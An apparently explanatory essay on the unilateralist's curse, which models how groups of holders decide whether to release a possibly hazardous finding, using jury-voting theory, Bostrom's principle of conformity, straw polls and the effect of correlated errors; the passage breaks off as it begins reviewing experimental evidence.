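The group's error rate depends on how finely each holder can judge. If fifteen rational holders each have only a yes-or-no impression that is right 75% of the time, the group releases 43% of bad findings and withholds 18% of good ones. If they have graded estimates with normally distributed errors, the group may release only 4% of bad findings and withhold 2% of good ones. A simple majority vote does much better in both cases.

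### From unanimous juries to holders

The theory comes from *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 paper on juries. Each juror forms a private impression of whether the defendant is guilty, and that impression is right with a fixed probability. The court convicts only if every juror votes to convict. For holders, a guilty defendant corresponds to a bad finding, conviction to withholding it and acquittal to releasing it. The group is therefore wrong when it withholds a good finding or releases a bad one.

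In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen explains why a unanimity rule may not protect the innocent, although many people think it does. A juror who assumes their vote is decisive may vote to convict despite believing the defendant innocent. If every juror reasons this way, a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent person.

### Why holders can't simply follow their impressions

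Suppose each of *n* holders sees a red or green light that is right with probability *p*, and releases the finding on green and withholds it on red. Good and bad findings are equally common, and releasing a bad one does as much harm as withholding a good one.

A holder who sees green is decisive only if the other *n* − 1 holders all saw red. The likelihood ratio of one green light and *n* − 1 red ones is:

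[*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *p*)/*p*]^(*n* − 1) = [(1 − *p*)/*p*]^(*n* − 2)

With two holders, the ratio of evidence for "good" to evidence for "bad" is 1, because the lights cancel out. With three or more, the ratio is less than 1, so the holder should withhold despite the green light. With fifteen holders and lights that are right 75% of the time, the evidence favours "bad" by about 1.6 million to 1. Following the lights is therefore not an equilibrium, because each holder would do better by changing.

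Having everyone withhold regardless of the light is not an equilibrium either, because a holder who sees green should then release. But if every holder releases on green, they return to the strategy they started with. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* describes this cycle and derives the equilibrium that ends it.

The regress stops only if holders release on green some of the time. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium if players may randomize. Here, holders who see red withhold, and those who see green release with some probability *r*. Any other holder then stays silent with probability 1 − *pr* if the finding is good and 1 − (1 − *p*)*r* if it is bad. For a holder who sees green to be willing to randomize, release must be no better or worse than withholding:

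[*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *pr*)/(1 − (1 − *p*)*r*)]^(*n* − 1) = 1

With fifteen holders and 75% accuracy, the green light has a ratio of 3, so the other fourteen holders' silences must have a combined ratio of one third. Each silence must then have a ratio of 0.925, which makes *r* about 0.145. A holder who sees red faces odds of 9 to 1 against release and withholds.

If the finding is good, each holder releases it with probability 0.75 × 0.145, or 0.109. The chance that all fifteen withhold it is 0.891 to the fifteenth power, or 17.7%. If the finding is bad, each releases it with probability 0.036, and the chance that at least one does is 42.6%. If the holders were naive, the chance that at least one would release a bad finding would be 98.7%.

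A lone holder should never randomize, because if release is probably good on a green light, it is best to release every time. Randomizing helps a group only because it keeps the holders from all acting on the same kind of weak evidence. They can get the same effect without tossing coins. Duggan and Martinelli describe a version in which jurors with equally strong evidence vote differently because of some private detail that has no bearing on guilt.

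### Worse than a single decider

If good and bad findings are equally common, the fifteen rational holders are wrong 30% of the time on average. That is better than the 49% for naive holders, but one person following one light would be wrong only 25% of the time. A majority vote among the fifteen would be wrong 1.7% of the time. The figures for other group sizes are:

| Number of holders | Chance of releasing on green | Bad findings released | Good findings withheld | Average error | Average error under majority vote |
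|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 70% | 43.7% | 10.8% | 27.3% | 15.6% |
| 5 | 43% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 28.8% | 10.4% |
| 15 | 15% | 42.6% | 17.7% | 30.2% | 1.7% |
| 101 | 2.2% | 42.3% | 19.0% | 30.7% | Practically 0 |

Adding holders beyond three hardly changes how often the group releases bad findings, but it makes the group withhold more good ones. Feddersen describes this effect in juries, where adding jurors can make an innocent defendant more likely to be convicted.

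The result is worse than a single decider because randomizing is an unreliable way of choosing one. It is as if each of the fifteen holders privately drew a lot, with a 14.5% chance of being selected, and only those selected acted on their own judgment. Nobody is selected 9% of the time, so the finding stays secret whatever its value. Three or more are selected 38% of the time, which gives a bad finding too many chances to be released. Selecting one or two people would work best, but the holders can't arrange that without coordinating.

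If the holders could agree that only one named person may release, that arrangement would also be an equilibrium, and a better one, because nobody would gain by breaking it. The named person should act on the light they see, since the others' silence carries no information. Another holder who sees green would be decisive only if the named person saw red, so the two lights would cancel out. This is consistent with McLennan's theorem, which covers only strategies that every holder uses alike.

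As the group grows, each holder's chance of releasing on green falls to roughly 2.2 divided by the number of holders. The average number who would release therefore approaches 1.65 for a good finding and 0.55 for a bad one. Because both averages stay small, whether anyone releases still depends heavily on chance. The proportion of bad findings released approaches 42.3%, and the proportion of good ones withheld approaches 19.2%.

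More accurate lights reduce these errors, but one person deciding alone is still wrong less often than a group. With lights that are right 90% of the time, a very large group is wrong 16% of the time on average, compared with 10% for one person. With lights that are right 60% of the time, the figures are 43% and 40%.

The errors can't vanish because the group's silence never becomes strong evidence. In equilibrium, the silence of all the other holders has to offset the evidence from one green light, so that silence is one third as likely when the finding is good as when it is bad, however many holders there are. A large group that withheld nearly every bad finding would therefore also withhold nearly a third of the good ones.

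The findings that stay secret therefore include good ones as well as bad. With fifteen holders, 24% of the secret findings are good, compared with under 2% if the holders vote by majority. In the jury version, Duggan and Martinelli prove that when each juror has a yes-or-no impression, a larger share of convicted defendants are innocent under unanimity than under majority or any other supermajority rule.

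As a bad release becomes more harmful relative to the benefit of a good one, the group releases fewer bad findings but withholds more good ones. If the harm is twice the benefit, fifteen holders release 19% of bad findings and withhold 52% of good ones. If the harm is more than three times the benefit, nobody ever releases, because one green light would not justify release even for a person acting alone.

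### Graded estimates do better

When holders have graded estimates, the cutoff in effect leaves the decision to the most confident ones, who are more likely to be right than holders picked at random.

Suppose a finding is equally likely to be good (worth +1) or bad (worth −1), and fifteen holders each estimate its worth with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. The equation for a common cutoff gives about 1.76. An estimate of 1.76 is about 34 times as likely if the finding is good as if it is bad. This is offset by the silence of the fourteen others who use the same cutoff, which is about 34 times as likely if the finding is bad.

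With this cutoff, the group releases 4.3% of bad findings and withholds 2.2% of good ones. Naive holders would release 92.5% of the bad ones. A person acting alone would release 15.9% of bad findings and withhold 15.9% of good ones, so the group does better here. It also makes fewer errors as it grows. Five holders release 7.8% of bad findings and withhold 5.3% of good ones, while a hundred release 1.4% and withhold 0.5%.

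Whether the errors vanish as the group grows depends on how strong a single holder's evidence can be. Duggan and Martinelli proved in their 2001 paper that a large jury's chance of error tends to zero unless the verdict must be unanimous and the likelihood ratio is bounded. In a 1998 draft, they had claimed that error under unanimity never vanishes, but their proof assumed a limit on the strength of evidence that doesn't hold for normally distributed noise.

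For holders, the evidence that matters is evidence in favour of release. As the group grows, the cutoff rises, so eventually only holders with the highest estimates release. If those estimates are almost conclusive, the few who do are almost always right. Conclusive evidence against release doesn't help in the same way, because a holder who has it can only withhold, and most of the others are withholding anyway.

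An example adapted from Duggan and Martinelli's draft illustrates this. Suppose each holder gives a finding a warning score, which follows an exponential distribution and averages 1 for good findings and 3 for bad ones. A score of 10 favours "bad" by about 260 to 1, and higher scores are even stronger evidence. But the lowest possible score, zero, favours "good" by only 3 to 1. A lone holder should release a finding if the score is below 1.65, and each of fifteen holders should release it only if their score is below 0.11. Both the lone holder and the group of fifteen release 42.3% of bad findings and withhold 19.2% of good ones. These error rates are the same for any number of holders, and the same as those of a huge group with red and green lights.

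The agreement is no coincidence. If the strongest possible evidence for release has a likelihood ratio of *L*, then with even odds and equal stakes the errors in a very large group tend to:

Bad findings released = 1 − *L*^(−1/(*L* − 1))

Good findings withheld = *L*^(−*L*/(*L* − 1))

*L* is 3 both for lights that are right 75% of the time and for the warning scores. With Laplace errors and a standard deviation of 1, *L* is about 17. At that value, a very large group releases 16% of bad findings and withholds 5% of good ones, which is only slightly better than one person's error rate of 12%. If *L* is 100, the group releases 4.5% of bad findings and withholds 1% of good ones.

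If errors are normally distributed, there is no limit to how strongly a single estimate can favor safety, but real judgments of hazard may well have one. If one holder in a hundred misunderstands a finding and becomes certain that it is safe, even the most favorable estimate can raise the odds of safety by little more than a factor of 100. The low error rates for large groups depend on how often very large errors occur, and nobody has much data on that.

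César Martinelli's *Convergence results for unanimous voting* (2002) finds that the errors vanish under the same condition Milgrom gave for prices to approach the true value in large auctions. The paper adds that convergence can be reasonably fast even in small committees. But it concludes that unanimity is not the best rule for people with common preferences, and that the rule makes sense only to protect minority views. By the same argument, the unilateral release rule is a poor choice for holders who all want the same thing, even if they reason perfectly.

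### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* for people who can each act alone. Under it, a holder who is trying to serve the common good should become less likely to act alone, by just enough that the group would be expected to avoid the excess if everyone did the same. The principle doesn't specify a method, so holders could share their information, adjust their own estimates as in the cutoff method, or defer to the group about what to do while keeping their own opinion of the finding.

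With fifteen holders, the main options compare as follows. The lights are right 75% of the time, and the graded estimates have normal errors as before:

| What the holders do | With lights: bad released | With lights: good withheld | With graded estimates: bad released | With graded estimates: good withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trusts their own impression | 98.7% | Practically 0 | 92.5% | Practically 0 |
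| Each allows for being decisive | 42.6% | 17.7% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| One designated person decides | 25% | 25% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| They pool all their information | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.005% | 0.005% |

Pooling is no better than voting when each holder has only a light, because the count of green lights contains all the information. With graded estimates, a vote loses some of it, since an estimate of +0.1 counts as much as one of +3. Even so, the vote is wrong less than one time in a thousand, and nobody has to work out a cutoff.

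To show that even an arbitrary decider can remove the bias, Bostrom and colleagues imagine a norm under which only the tallest person able to act may do so. They say this norm nearly matches the cutoff method when there are five agents, which somewhat overstates its performance. In their model, true values follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and someone who knew the true value of every finding would gain 0.40 per finding on average. Naive holders would gain 0.21, the tallest holder acting alone 0.28, holders using the right cutoff 0.33, a majority vote 0.35 and full pooling 0.36. Letting the tallest decide therefore captures a little over half of the cutoff method's improvement over naive holders.

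The principle sets a lower standard than it seems to, because it concerns how many initiatives are taken, not whether they are the right ones. The tallest holder releases about the right number of findings, but many of them are the wrong ones. If half of all findings were good, a group that tossed a single coin for each finding would also release the right number. By contrast, fifteen rational holders with lights release 62% of all findings when only half are good, so some of the excess remains.

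A majority vote requires the holders to communicate. For groups that can't, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each holder imagine a vote among everyone able to act, and release only if the majority would favour it. They expect this to help if the most optimistic holders realize that they are unusually optimistic.

An imagined vote helps only if a holder has some evidence, other than its own result, of what people think, such as a survey or an established practice in the field. Suppose one of five laboratories sees green and knows nothing about the other four. It should think the finding is probably good, and therefore that most of the others probably saw green too. It would calculate a 78% chance that a majority would favour release, and so would go ahead. Every other laboratory that saw green would reach the same conclusion, so the group would release exactly as often as naive holders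 do.

Any vote, real or imagined, also requires deciding who should take part. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people may be unable to act because they thought the project was a bad idea and never developed the means. Leaving them out biases the vote towards release. The people whom a release would harm might also deserve a say. But it seems unfair to include somebody who intends to release the finding even if they lose.

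Holders can instead defer to existing laws and institutions. This works well within one country, but if laws differ between countries, the most permissive country decides. A group can also set up a new procedure. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together.

Handing the decision to a more cautious authority creates another problem. *Voting to persuade* (Wong, Yang and Zhao, 2024) analyses committees that advise a decision maker who sees every vote but can't promise to follow a particular voting rule. If the decision maker is much more cautious than the committee, only a unanimous vote for change may be persuasive. If the gap is large enough, even a unanimous vote won't be, because the members' willingness to vote yes makes each yes weaker evidence. An authority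 that is far more worried about release than the holders are might therefore learn nothing from their votes.

Bostrom and colleagues take seriously the objection that conformity would have prevented much of history's progress, which often began with people who defied their contemporaries. They reply that people may remember their successes better than their failures. They also suggest that past scholars were too deferential for other reasons, so the unilateralist's curse may have helped by pushing them to act more often. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the case for conformity depend on the field. Where fear or custom already keeps people quiet, asking them to be more cautious could make decisions worse.

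### What a straw poll can fix

The bad results for rational jurors come from models in which they never talk to each other before voting. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) objects that real jurors do talk, and that a jury that can't agree usually ends in a mistrial rather than an acquittal. If either feature is added to the model, voting according to their own view of the evidence is an equilibrium for jurors under fairly general conditions. Unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

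Mistrials help because they make a juror's vote decisive in two situations. It can prevent a conviction when all the others vote to convict, or an acquittal when all the others vote to acquit. Being decisive is therefore weaker evidence of guilt than it would be without mistrials. Holders have nothing like a mistrial, because a single release decides the outcome for the whole group.

Communication helps here too. Suppose the fifteen holders with lights take a *straw poll*, a non-binding vote, before acting. If they all report honestly, each learns how many lights were green. They all want release if the count is eight or more, and secrecy otherwise. Any of them can still act alone, but none has a reason to go against the count, so the error rate falls from 30% to 1.7%.

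Honest reporting is an equilibrium because a holder's report matters only if the other fourteen lights are split seven to seven. The holder's own light then breaks the tie, and a false report would lead everyone, including the holder, to the wrong choice.

One yes-or-no poll can't convey graded estimates in full. Duggan and Martinelli point out that jurors can share their signals through a finite number of straw votes if only finitely many signals are possible, but that finer shades of opinion are harder to share. This matters little for holders, because even a single poll would lower their error rate to that of a majority vote.

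A more serious obstacle is that the holders have to find each other. Bostrom and colleagues observe that people in this position may not know who else is in it, and that the dispute may be about whether to share the information at all. Polling laboratories that already have a finding reveals little to them, but a laboratory that asks around to find out who has it may give the idea to one that doesn't.

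A straw poll also relies on the holders wanting the same thing. *Communication and Voting* (Doraszelski, Gerardi and Squintani, 2004) explains that the argument for honest communication still works if people's preferences are close enough, but that people whose preferences differ more are tempted to manipulate the group.

In the example of the fifteen holders with lights, eight green lights and seven red ones put the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of release. A holder who thinks a bad release does twice as much harm as a good one does good would accept release on that evidence, and so reports honestly. A holder who thinks it does ten times as much harm would want at least nine green lights. If the other fourteen are split seven to seven, this holder does better by reporting red after seeing green.

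Coughlan showed that in the standard jury model, members will not all share their information honestly if their preferences can still conflict after everything has been shared. *Consistency and Communication in Committees* (Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement, 2013) finds that honest sharing is possible in many such cases if the model accounts for how consistent the pieces of information are with each other.

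Under the unilateral release rule, even honest sharing may not be enough. Suppose the poll shows seven green lights and eight red, which favours secrecy by 3 to 1. A holder who thinks the benefit of a good release is five times the harm of a bad one will still want to release, and can do so without anyone's consent. All fifteen agree on the evidence, but one of them weighs the outcomes differently, so the finding comes out.

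## What changes when the holders' errors are correlated?

Correlated errors weaken the unilateralist's curse. If five naive holders have a finding worth −1, at least one of them will release it 58% of the time when their errors are independent, about 41% of the time when the correlation is 0.5, and 16% of the time when their errors are identical. Correlation also makes voting and pooling less useful, since averaging can't remove a mistake that everybody shares.

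### Shared error and private error

Laboratories that rely on the same flawed study will tend to misjudge a finding in the same direction. They may still read the study differently, so each laboratory's error has a part common to all of them and a part of its own:

Error = √*r* × *S* + √(1 − *r*) × *P*

*S* is a random number shared by all holders, while each holder has a separate *P*. All are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square roots keep the standard deviation of each holder's total error at 1, so each holder is as accurate as before. They also make the correlation between any two holders' errors equal to *r*. *Geometric Covering using Random Fields* (2023) uses the same split to find the chance that the largest of several correlated normal variables passes a threshold.

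The shared part of the error averages zero and moves every estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't affect who is most optimistic. The average highest error is therefore √(1 − *r*) times what it would be with independent errors. For five holders, it is 1.16 at *r* = 0, 0.82 at 0.5, 0.37 at 0.9 and zero at 1.

Once *S* has a particular value, only the private errors still vary, and they are independent. The chance that everyone withholds is then a simple product, as in the independent case, and averaging over the possible values of *S* gives:

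Chance of release = 1 − average of *Φ*((−*V* − √*r* × *S*)/√(1 − *r*))^*N*

Suppose five holders have a finding worth −1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Let *S* be the shared part of the error, measured in its standard deviations. If *S* is 0, a holder releases only if the private part of their error is above 1, which is 1.41 of its standard deviations. Each holder has a 7.9% chance of that, so the chance that at least one of the five releases is 34%. If *S* is +1, everyone starts 0.71 too optimistic, and the chance of a release rises to 87%. If *S* is −1, it falls to 4%. The average over all values of *S* is 41%.

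| Number of holders | Chance of releasing a finding worth −1 if *r* = 0 | If *r* = 0.5 | If *r* = 0.9 | If *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 26% | 16% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% | 34% | 16% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 84% | 41% | 16% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 96% | 51% | 16% |

In the last column, all the holders have the same estimate, so they either all release or all withhold, and the risk is no greater with five holders than with one.

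### Why the chance falls as the correlation rises

On average, 0.79 of the five laboratories misjudge a finding worth −1 as good, whatever the correlation between their errors. When the errors are independent, these misjudgments are spread over many findings, usually with only one or two laboratories misjudging the same one, whereas correlation concentrates them on fewer findings, each misjudged by more laboratories. Because one release does as much damage as five, the group does better when the misjudgments coincide.

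By Slepian's inequality, which David Slepian proved in 1962, raising the correlations between jointly normal variables while keeping their variances fixed raises the chance that they all fall on the same side of their thresholds (*Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms*, 2026). Everyone withholds a finding worth −1 when all the errors are at most +1. This becomes more likely as *r* rises, so release becomes less likely.

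With two holders the reason is visible in a formula. If the correlation rises slightly, the chance that both errors are at most *t* grows at a rate equal to the height of their joint density at the point where both errors equal *t*:

exp(−*t*²/(1 + *r*)) / (2π√(1 − *r*²))

This is always positive. At *t* = 1, the chance that both withhold rises from 71% to 75% as *r* goes from 0 to 0.5. The proof for larger groups raises the correlations gradually in the same way.

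The inequality also applies when some pairs are more correlated than others. *A Sharp Lower-tail Bound for Gaussian Maxima with Application to Bootstrap Methods* (2018) points out that the equal-correlation case bounds all the others. If no two of the five laboratories have a correlation above 0.5, their chance of releasing the finding is at least 41%, and if no two have a negative correlation, it is at most 58%.

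Negative correlation makes a harmful release slightly more likely. If two laboratories always err by the same amount in opposite directions, at least one of them releases a finding worth −1 32% of the time, compared with 29% for independent errors. The effect is small in large groups, where the errors can't all be opposites of each other. A calculation in *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) implies that in large groups, independent errors make the average highest error about as large as it can be under any correlation.

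Slepian's inequality can fail if the errors are not jointly normal. Suppose two laboratories usually make identical errors but never both overestimate a finding by more than 1. Each laboratory's errors can still be normally distributed, and the correlation between them can be about 0.35. But the laboratories never both release a finding worth −1, so the chance that at least one does is again 32%. The risk of a mistaken release depends on whether holders share their large overestimates, which a single correlation figure may not reveal.

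### Why more holders still make release certain

For any correlation below 1, the probability of release still approaches 1 as the number of holders grows. The private errors have no upper limit, so with enough holders, one private error will outweigh even a very pessimistic shared error.

The process can be extremely slow, though, because the private errors are smaller. Release of a finding worth −1 becomes more likely than not with five holders when errors are independent, eight or nine when the correlation is 0.5, and about 760 when it is 0.9. A field whose members think very alike may therefore never be large enough for the limit to matter.

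Private errors with a maximum size are again an exception. Suppose half the variance is shared, as in the middle of the table, but the private errors are spread evenly between −1.22 and +1.22. Even an infinite number of holders would then release a finding worth −1 only 62% of the time, because in the other cases the shared error lowers everyone's estimate too much for even the largest private error to make it positive.

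When a finding is good, extra holders protect less against one holder's excessive caution if their errors are correlated. Five holders almost never all withhold a finding worth +1 if their errors are independent, but they do so 1.5% of the time at a correlation of 0.5 and 16% of the time at a correlation of 1.

### How much caution correlated errors call for

The others' silence is weaker evidence against release if they share the holder's errors. In the earlier example of a finding worth either +1 or −1, the silence of four naive laboratories favours "bad" by 790 to 1 if their errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.5, it favours "bad" by only 29 to 1. At a correlation of 1, the ratio is 5 to 1, the same as for one laboratory's silence. The ratios for correlated errors are still too high for a fifth laboratory that shares the error, because its own estimate already contains much of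 this evidence.

For two holders the cutoff can again be worked out by hand. Suppose true values and errors both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the holders' estimates are *x* and *y*, the expected value of release is:

(*x* + *y*)/(3 + *r*)

At *r* = 0 this expression equals (*x* + *y*)/3, as in the independent case. At *r* = 1 the estimates are identical and it becomes *x*/2, which is what a holder acting alone would calculate. Whatever the correlation, release breaks even when the two estimates sum to zero, so the cutoff *T* must meet the same condition as before, that the other holder's estimate averages −*T* when it is below *T*.

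A holder whose own estimate is *T* expects the other's to average (1 + *r*)*T*/2, with a variance of 2 − (1 + *r*)²/2. As *r* rises, the other's estimate moves closer to the holder's own and becomes easier to predict. Applying the standard formula for the average of a normal variable below a limit, and simplifying, gives:

*T* = *c* × *φ*(*cT*/2)/*Φ*(*cT*/2), where *c* = √(2(1 − *r*)/(3 + *r*))

As before, *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve. At a correlation of 0.5, *c* is 0.535 and the solution is about 0.39. To check this, suppose one holder's estimate is 0.39. The other holder's estimate then has a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.94. In the cases where it is below 0.39, it averages −0.39, which cancels the first holder's estimate.

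| Error correlation | *c* | Common cutoff | Best cutoff if the other holder is naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.816 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.535 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.226 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the rule of thumb for larger groups, holders subtract the average highest error from their estimate. When errors are correlated, they first multiply that average by √(1 − *r*). For two holders, the adjusted average is 0.40 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.18 at 0.9, almost exactly the cutoffs in the table. For five, it is 0.82 and 0.37.

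The multiplied correction depends only on the private errors, and these are what make holders disagree with each other about the same finding. So a holder doesn't have to know the correlation to use the rule. If five laboratories' estimates of a finding typically scatter around their common average with a standard deviation of 0.7, the correction is about 0.8, however large their shared error is. (A shared error still calls for ordinary Bayesian caution if most findings of this kind are bad, but it would do so for a lone holder too.)

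Holders who overlook the correlation will be too cautious. Suppose five holders' errors have a correlation of 0.9, but each holder uses 1.13, the cutoff for independent errors. They release about 3.5% of findings worth −1 but withhold 40% of findings worth +1. With a cutoff of 0.37, they would make each mistake about 15% of the time, roughly as often as one holder acting alone.

### Shared error also survives a vote

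If the holders pool their estimates and act on the average, the private errors tend to cancel out but the shared error doesn't. The variance of the average error is:

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*

With independent errors, this falls towards zero as the group grows. With a correlation of 0.5, it can't fall below 0.5, so the average of a million estimates is only as accurate as the average of two independent ones. At 0.9, the million are worth little more than one. The following figures are for a finding worth −1:

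| Error correlation | Any one of five may release | Majority of five | Average of five estimates | Average of a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 3.1% | 1.3% | Practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 10.6% | 9.8% | 7.9% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 15.0% | 14.9% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Replacing unilateral release with a majority vote prevents 55 mistaken releases in every hundred when errors are independent, 31 when their correlation is 0.5 and only 11 when it is 0.9. Bostrom and colleagues similarly say that a majority vote tends to reduce systematic bias if the individual biases are at least partly independent.

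Consulting someone with different sources of error can help more than consulting more of the same people. Suppose five laboratories' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding a sixth laboratory of the same kind lowers the chance that their average wrongly favours release from 9.8% to 9.5%. Adding an equally accurate outsider whose errors are independent of theirs, and weighting the outsider's estimate properly, lowers it to 5.1%. But if the newcomer can also release the finding alone, and everyone is naive, adding the outsider is more dangerous. It raises the chance of a bad release from 41% to 51%, while adding the sixth laboratory raises it to 45%.

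### Do correlated votes still lead to the truth?

Condorcet's theorem assumes independent votes, and political scientists have disagreed about how much of it holds without that assumption. Krishna Ladha's 1992 paper on free speech and correlated votes is fairly optimistic. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) attributes the dependence in Ladha's work to a few dominant schools of thought, which arise where people can't speak freely. In models of this type, a large majority still becomes almost certain to be right if the votes aren't too highly correlated, and correlation mainly slows the improvement.

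When free speech creates more schools of thought, majority votes improve, but unilateral release becomes more dangerous unless the holders raise their cutoffs. Suppose fifteen laboratories belong to five schools of three. Members of a school always make the same error, and the schools err independently, so the fifteen act like five independent holders. If a finding is worth −1, a majority wrongly favours release 3.1% of the time, but at least one laboratory releases it 58% of the time. If all fifteen belonged to a single school, both figures would be 16%.

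Dietrich and List are less optimistic than Ladha because their jurors all see the same body of evidence. Their example is an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to the scene of a crime. Adding jurors can help the jury interpret the hair correctly, but it can't reveal that the hair is misleading. The jurors' errors are therefore correlated. An observer who knew that a defendant was guilty and saw ten jurors vote to acquit would suspect that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too.

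In the model, an ideal reader of the evidence would sometimes reach the wrong verdict. Each juror independently agrees with the ideal reader more than half the time. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal reader, so the majority's chance of being right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

Suppose laboratories share evidence about a finding that points the right way 90% of the time, and each laboratory independently reads it correctly 80% of the time. A single laboratory is then right 74% of the time, and a majority of a very large group is right 90% of the time, the limit set by the shared evidence. Under the unilateral rule, five naive laboratories release a bad finding 71% of the time, compared with 78% for five independent laboratories that are each right 74% of the time. As more laboratories join, the chance of a bad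 release still tends to 100%, because each laboratory has a 20% chance of misreading the evidence even when it correctly points to danger.

Correlated errors limit what a holder can learn from silence. The silence of four of these laboratories favours "bad" by 8.7 to 1, compared with 66 to 1 if they were independent and equally accurate. However many laboratories stay silent, the ratio can't exceed 9 to 1, the likelihood ratio of the evidence itself. Dietrich and List draw the same conclusion about unanimous juries. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and the evidence is misleading 10% of the time, even ten million votes to convict can't raise the probability of guilt above 90%, so a court that required 95% could never convict.

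Ladha's result and Dietrich and List's are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what happens as a group grows. The group can keep improving if each new member brings some separate evidence, but not if new members only reinterpret the evidence the others already have. The model with a fixed correlation *r* is an example of the second case, which is why the last column of the voting table doesn't fall to zero at a correlation of 0.5. Dietrich and List's assumption seems closer to the truth for several laboratories that have reached the same finding by similar methods.

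### When unanimity is weaker evidence than a split vote

A group may be independent most of the time and occasionally not independent at all, like the judges under outside pressure in *When consensus acquits*. Torun Dewan wrote that paper to explain a strange rule in the Talmud, under which the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, had to acquit a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Dewan calls a court under such pressure captured. If *λ* is the probability of capture, and each of *n* judges in a free court is independently right with probability *p*, the likelihood ratio of a unanimous conviction is:

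[(1 − *λ*)*p*^*n* + *λ*] / [(1 − *λ*)(1 − *p*)^*n* + *λ*]

With five judges who are each right 75% of the time, the likelihood ratio for a unanimous guilty vote is 243 if capture is impossible, but only 3.1 if there is a 10% chance of it. A four-to-one vote for guilt has a ratio of 27 in both cases, because a captured court would have no dissenter, so the dissent shows that the judges were free to disagree. With these numbers, a four-to-one vote is stronger evidence of guilt than a unanimous one if the chance of capture is above 0.8%.

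Imitation has a similar effect. Dewan distinguishes capture from a cascade, in which people copy those who went before them, because a cascade starts from somebody's real evidence and so still carries some information about the truth. But copying can make a unanimous vote weaker evidence than a split one. Suppose five reviewers of a finding are each right 75% of the time, and there is a 10% chance that they all repeat one reviewer's opinion instead of judging independently. Five votes that the finding is dangerous then have a likelihood ratio of 11, well below the 27 for a vote of four to one.

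This argument holds only if dissent is a reliable sign of independence, which requires false dissent to be rare. Dewan acknowledges that a captured court can stage a dissent to look free, and that managed courts in modern autocracies often leave some real dissenters in place. Well-meaning laboratories have little reason to stage dissent, so copying is the more likely problem among them.

### Where correlation comes from, and how to judge it

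Shared data are the most obvious source of correlated errors. If every laboratory relies on the same animal experiments to judge how dangerous a virus is, a flaw in those experiments misleads all of them. People with the same training may also make the same assumptions about how easily a weapon-maker could use a result, even if they have never met. Discussion can reduce private errors but leave shared errors in place, or even add new ones. In an earlier version of their paper, Dietrich and List (2002) allow for this by counting the jurors' deliberations as part of the common evidence.

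Advisers are another source of correlation. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, observes that researchers who had made flu viruses more dangerous answered their critics partly by citing reviews from colleagues with closely aligned priorities. Such reviews may catch one researcher's mistake, but they are unlikely to catch a mistake that the whole field makes. Armstrong also gives a reason why errors about extreme risks might be *less* correlated. There is little data on very rare disasters, so conclusions depend heavily on the choice of model, different people reach very different views, and the curse "bites harder". This is plausible if researchers choose their models separately, but if a field has settled on one standard model, its members' errors could be highly correlated even when data is scarce.

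If five laboratories' estimates are close together, they may all be accurate, or they may all be wrong by a similar amount. The scatter of the estimates measures only the errors private to each laboratory. To measure the error they share, a holder needs to compare estimates of past findings' value with what that value later proved to be.

A simple count can then give a rough estimate of the correlation. For jointly normal errors, a result known as Sheppard's formula gives the chance that two holders err on the same side, both too optimistic or both too pessimistic:

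½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

The arcsine is in radians. Two laboratories with independent errors err in the same direction half the time. This rises to 67% of the time at a correlation of 0.5 and 86% at 0.9. Estimating the correlation from past cases takes many of them. If two laboratories erred in the same direction in about two thirds of twenty findings, the true correlation could plausibly be anything from about zero to 0.9. Few fields have even twenty hazardous findings whose full consequences anyone knows.

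Without such a record, a holder can ask whether the others ran their own experiments, used the same risk model, consulted the same expert or followed the first laboratory to decide. The holders can also prevent some of the correlation by writing down their estimates before they hear anyone else's. The Sanhedrin's junior judges spoke first so that they wouldn't defer to their seniors. Recording estimates independently prevents imitation, but it doesn't correct a mistake in the data all the holders used.

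## Do people allow for being decisive in experiments and real auctions?

People allow for being decisive in some settings but not in others. Students in voting experiments often vote against their own evidence when this helps their group, and experienced oil companies seem to have bid cautiously enough. But in the experiments that most resemble a unilateral release, people usually act alone too often, and they seem to become only slightly more careful as more people gain the power to act. This is probably because most people find it hard to draw conclusions from an event they can only imagine.

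### When any one person can open the other box

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test, with eight experiments on 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies on 847. The people who could make a risky event happen shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it. Some experiments gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and others were economic games with members of the public.

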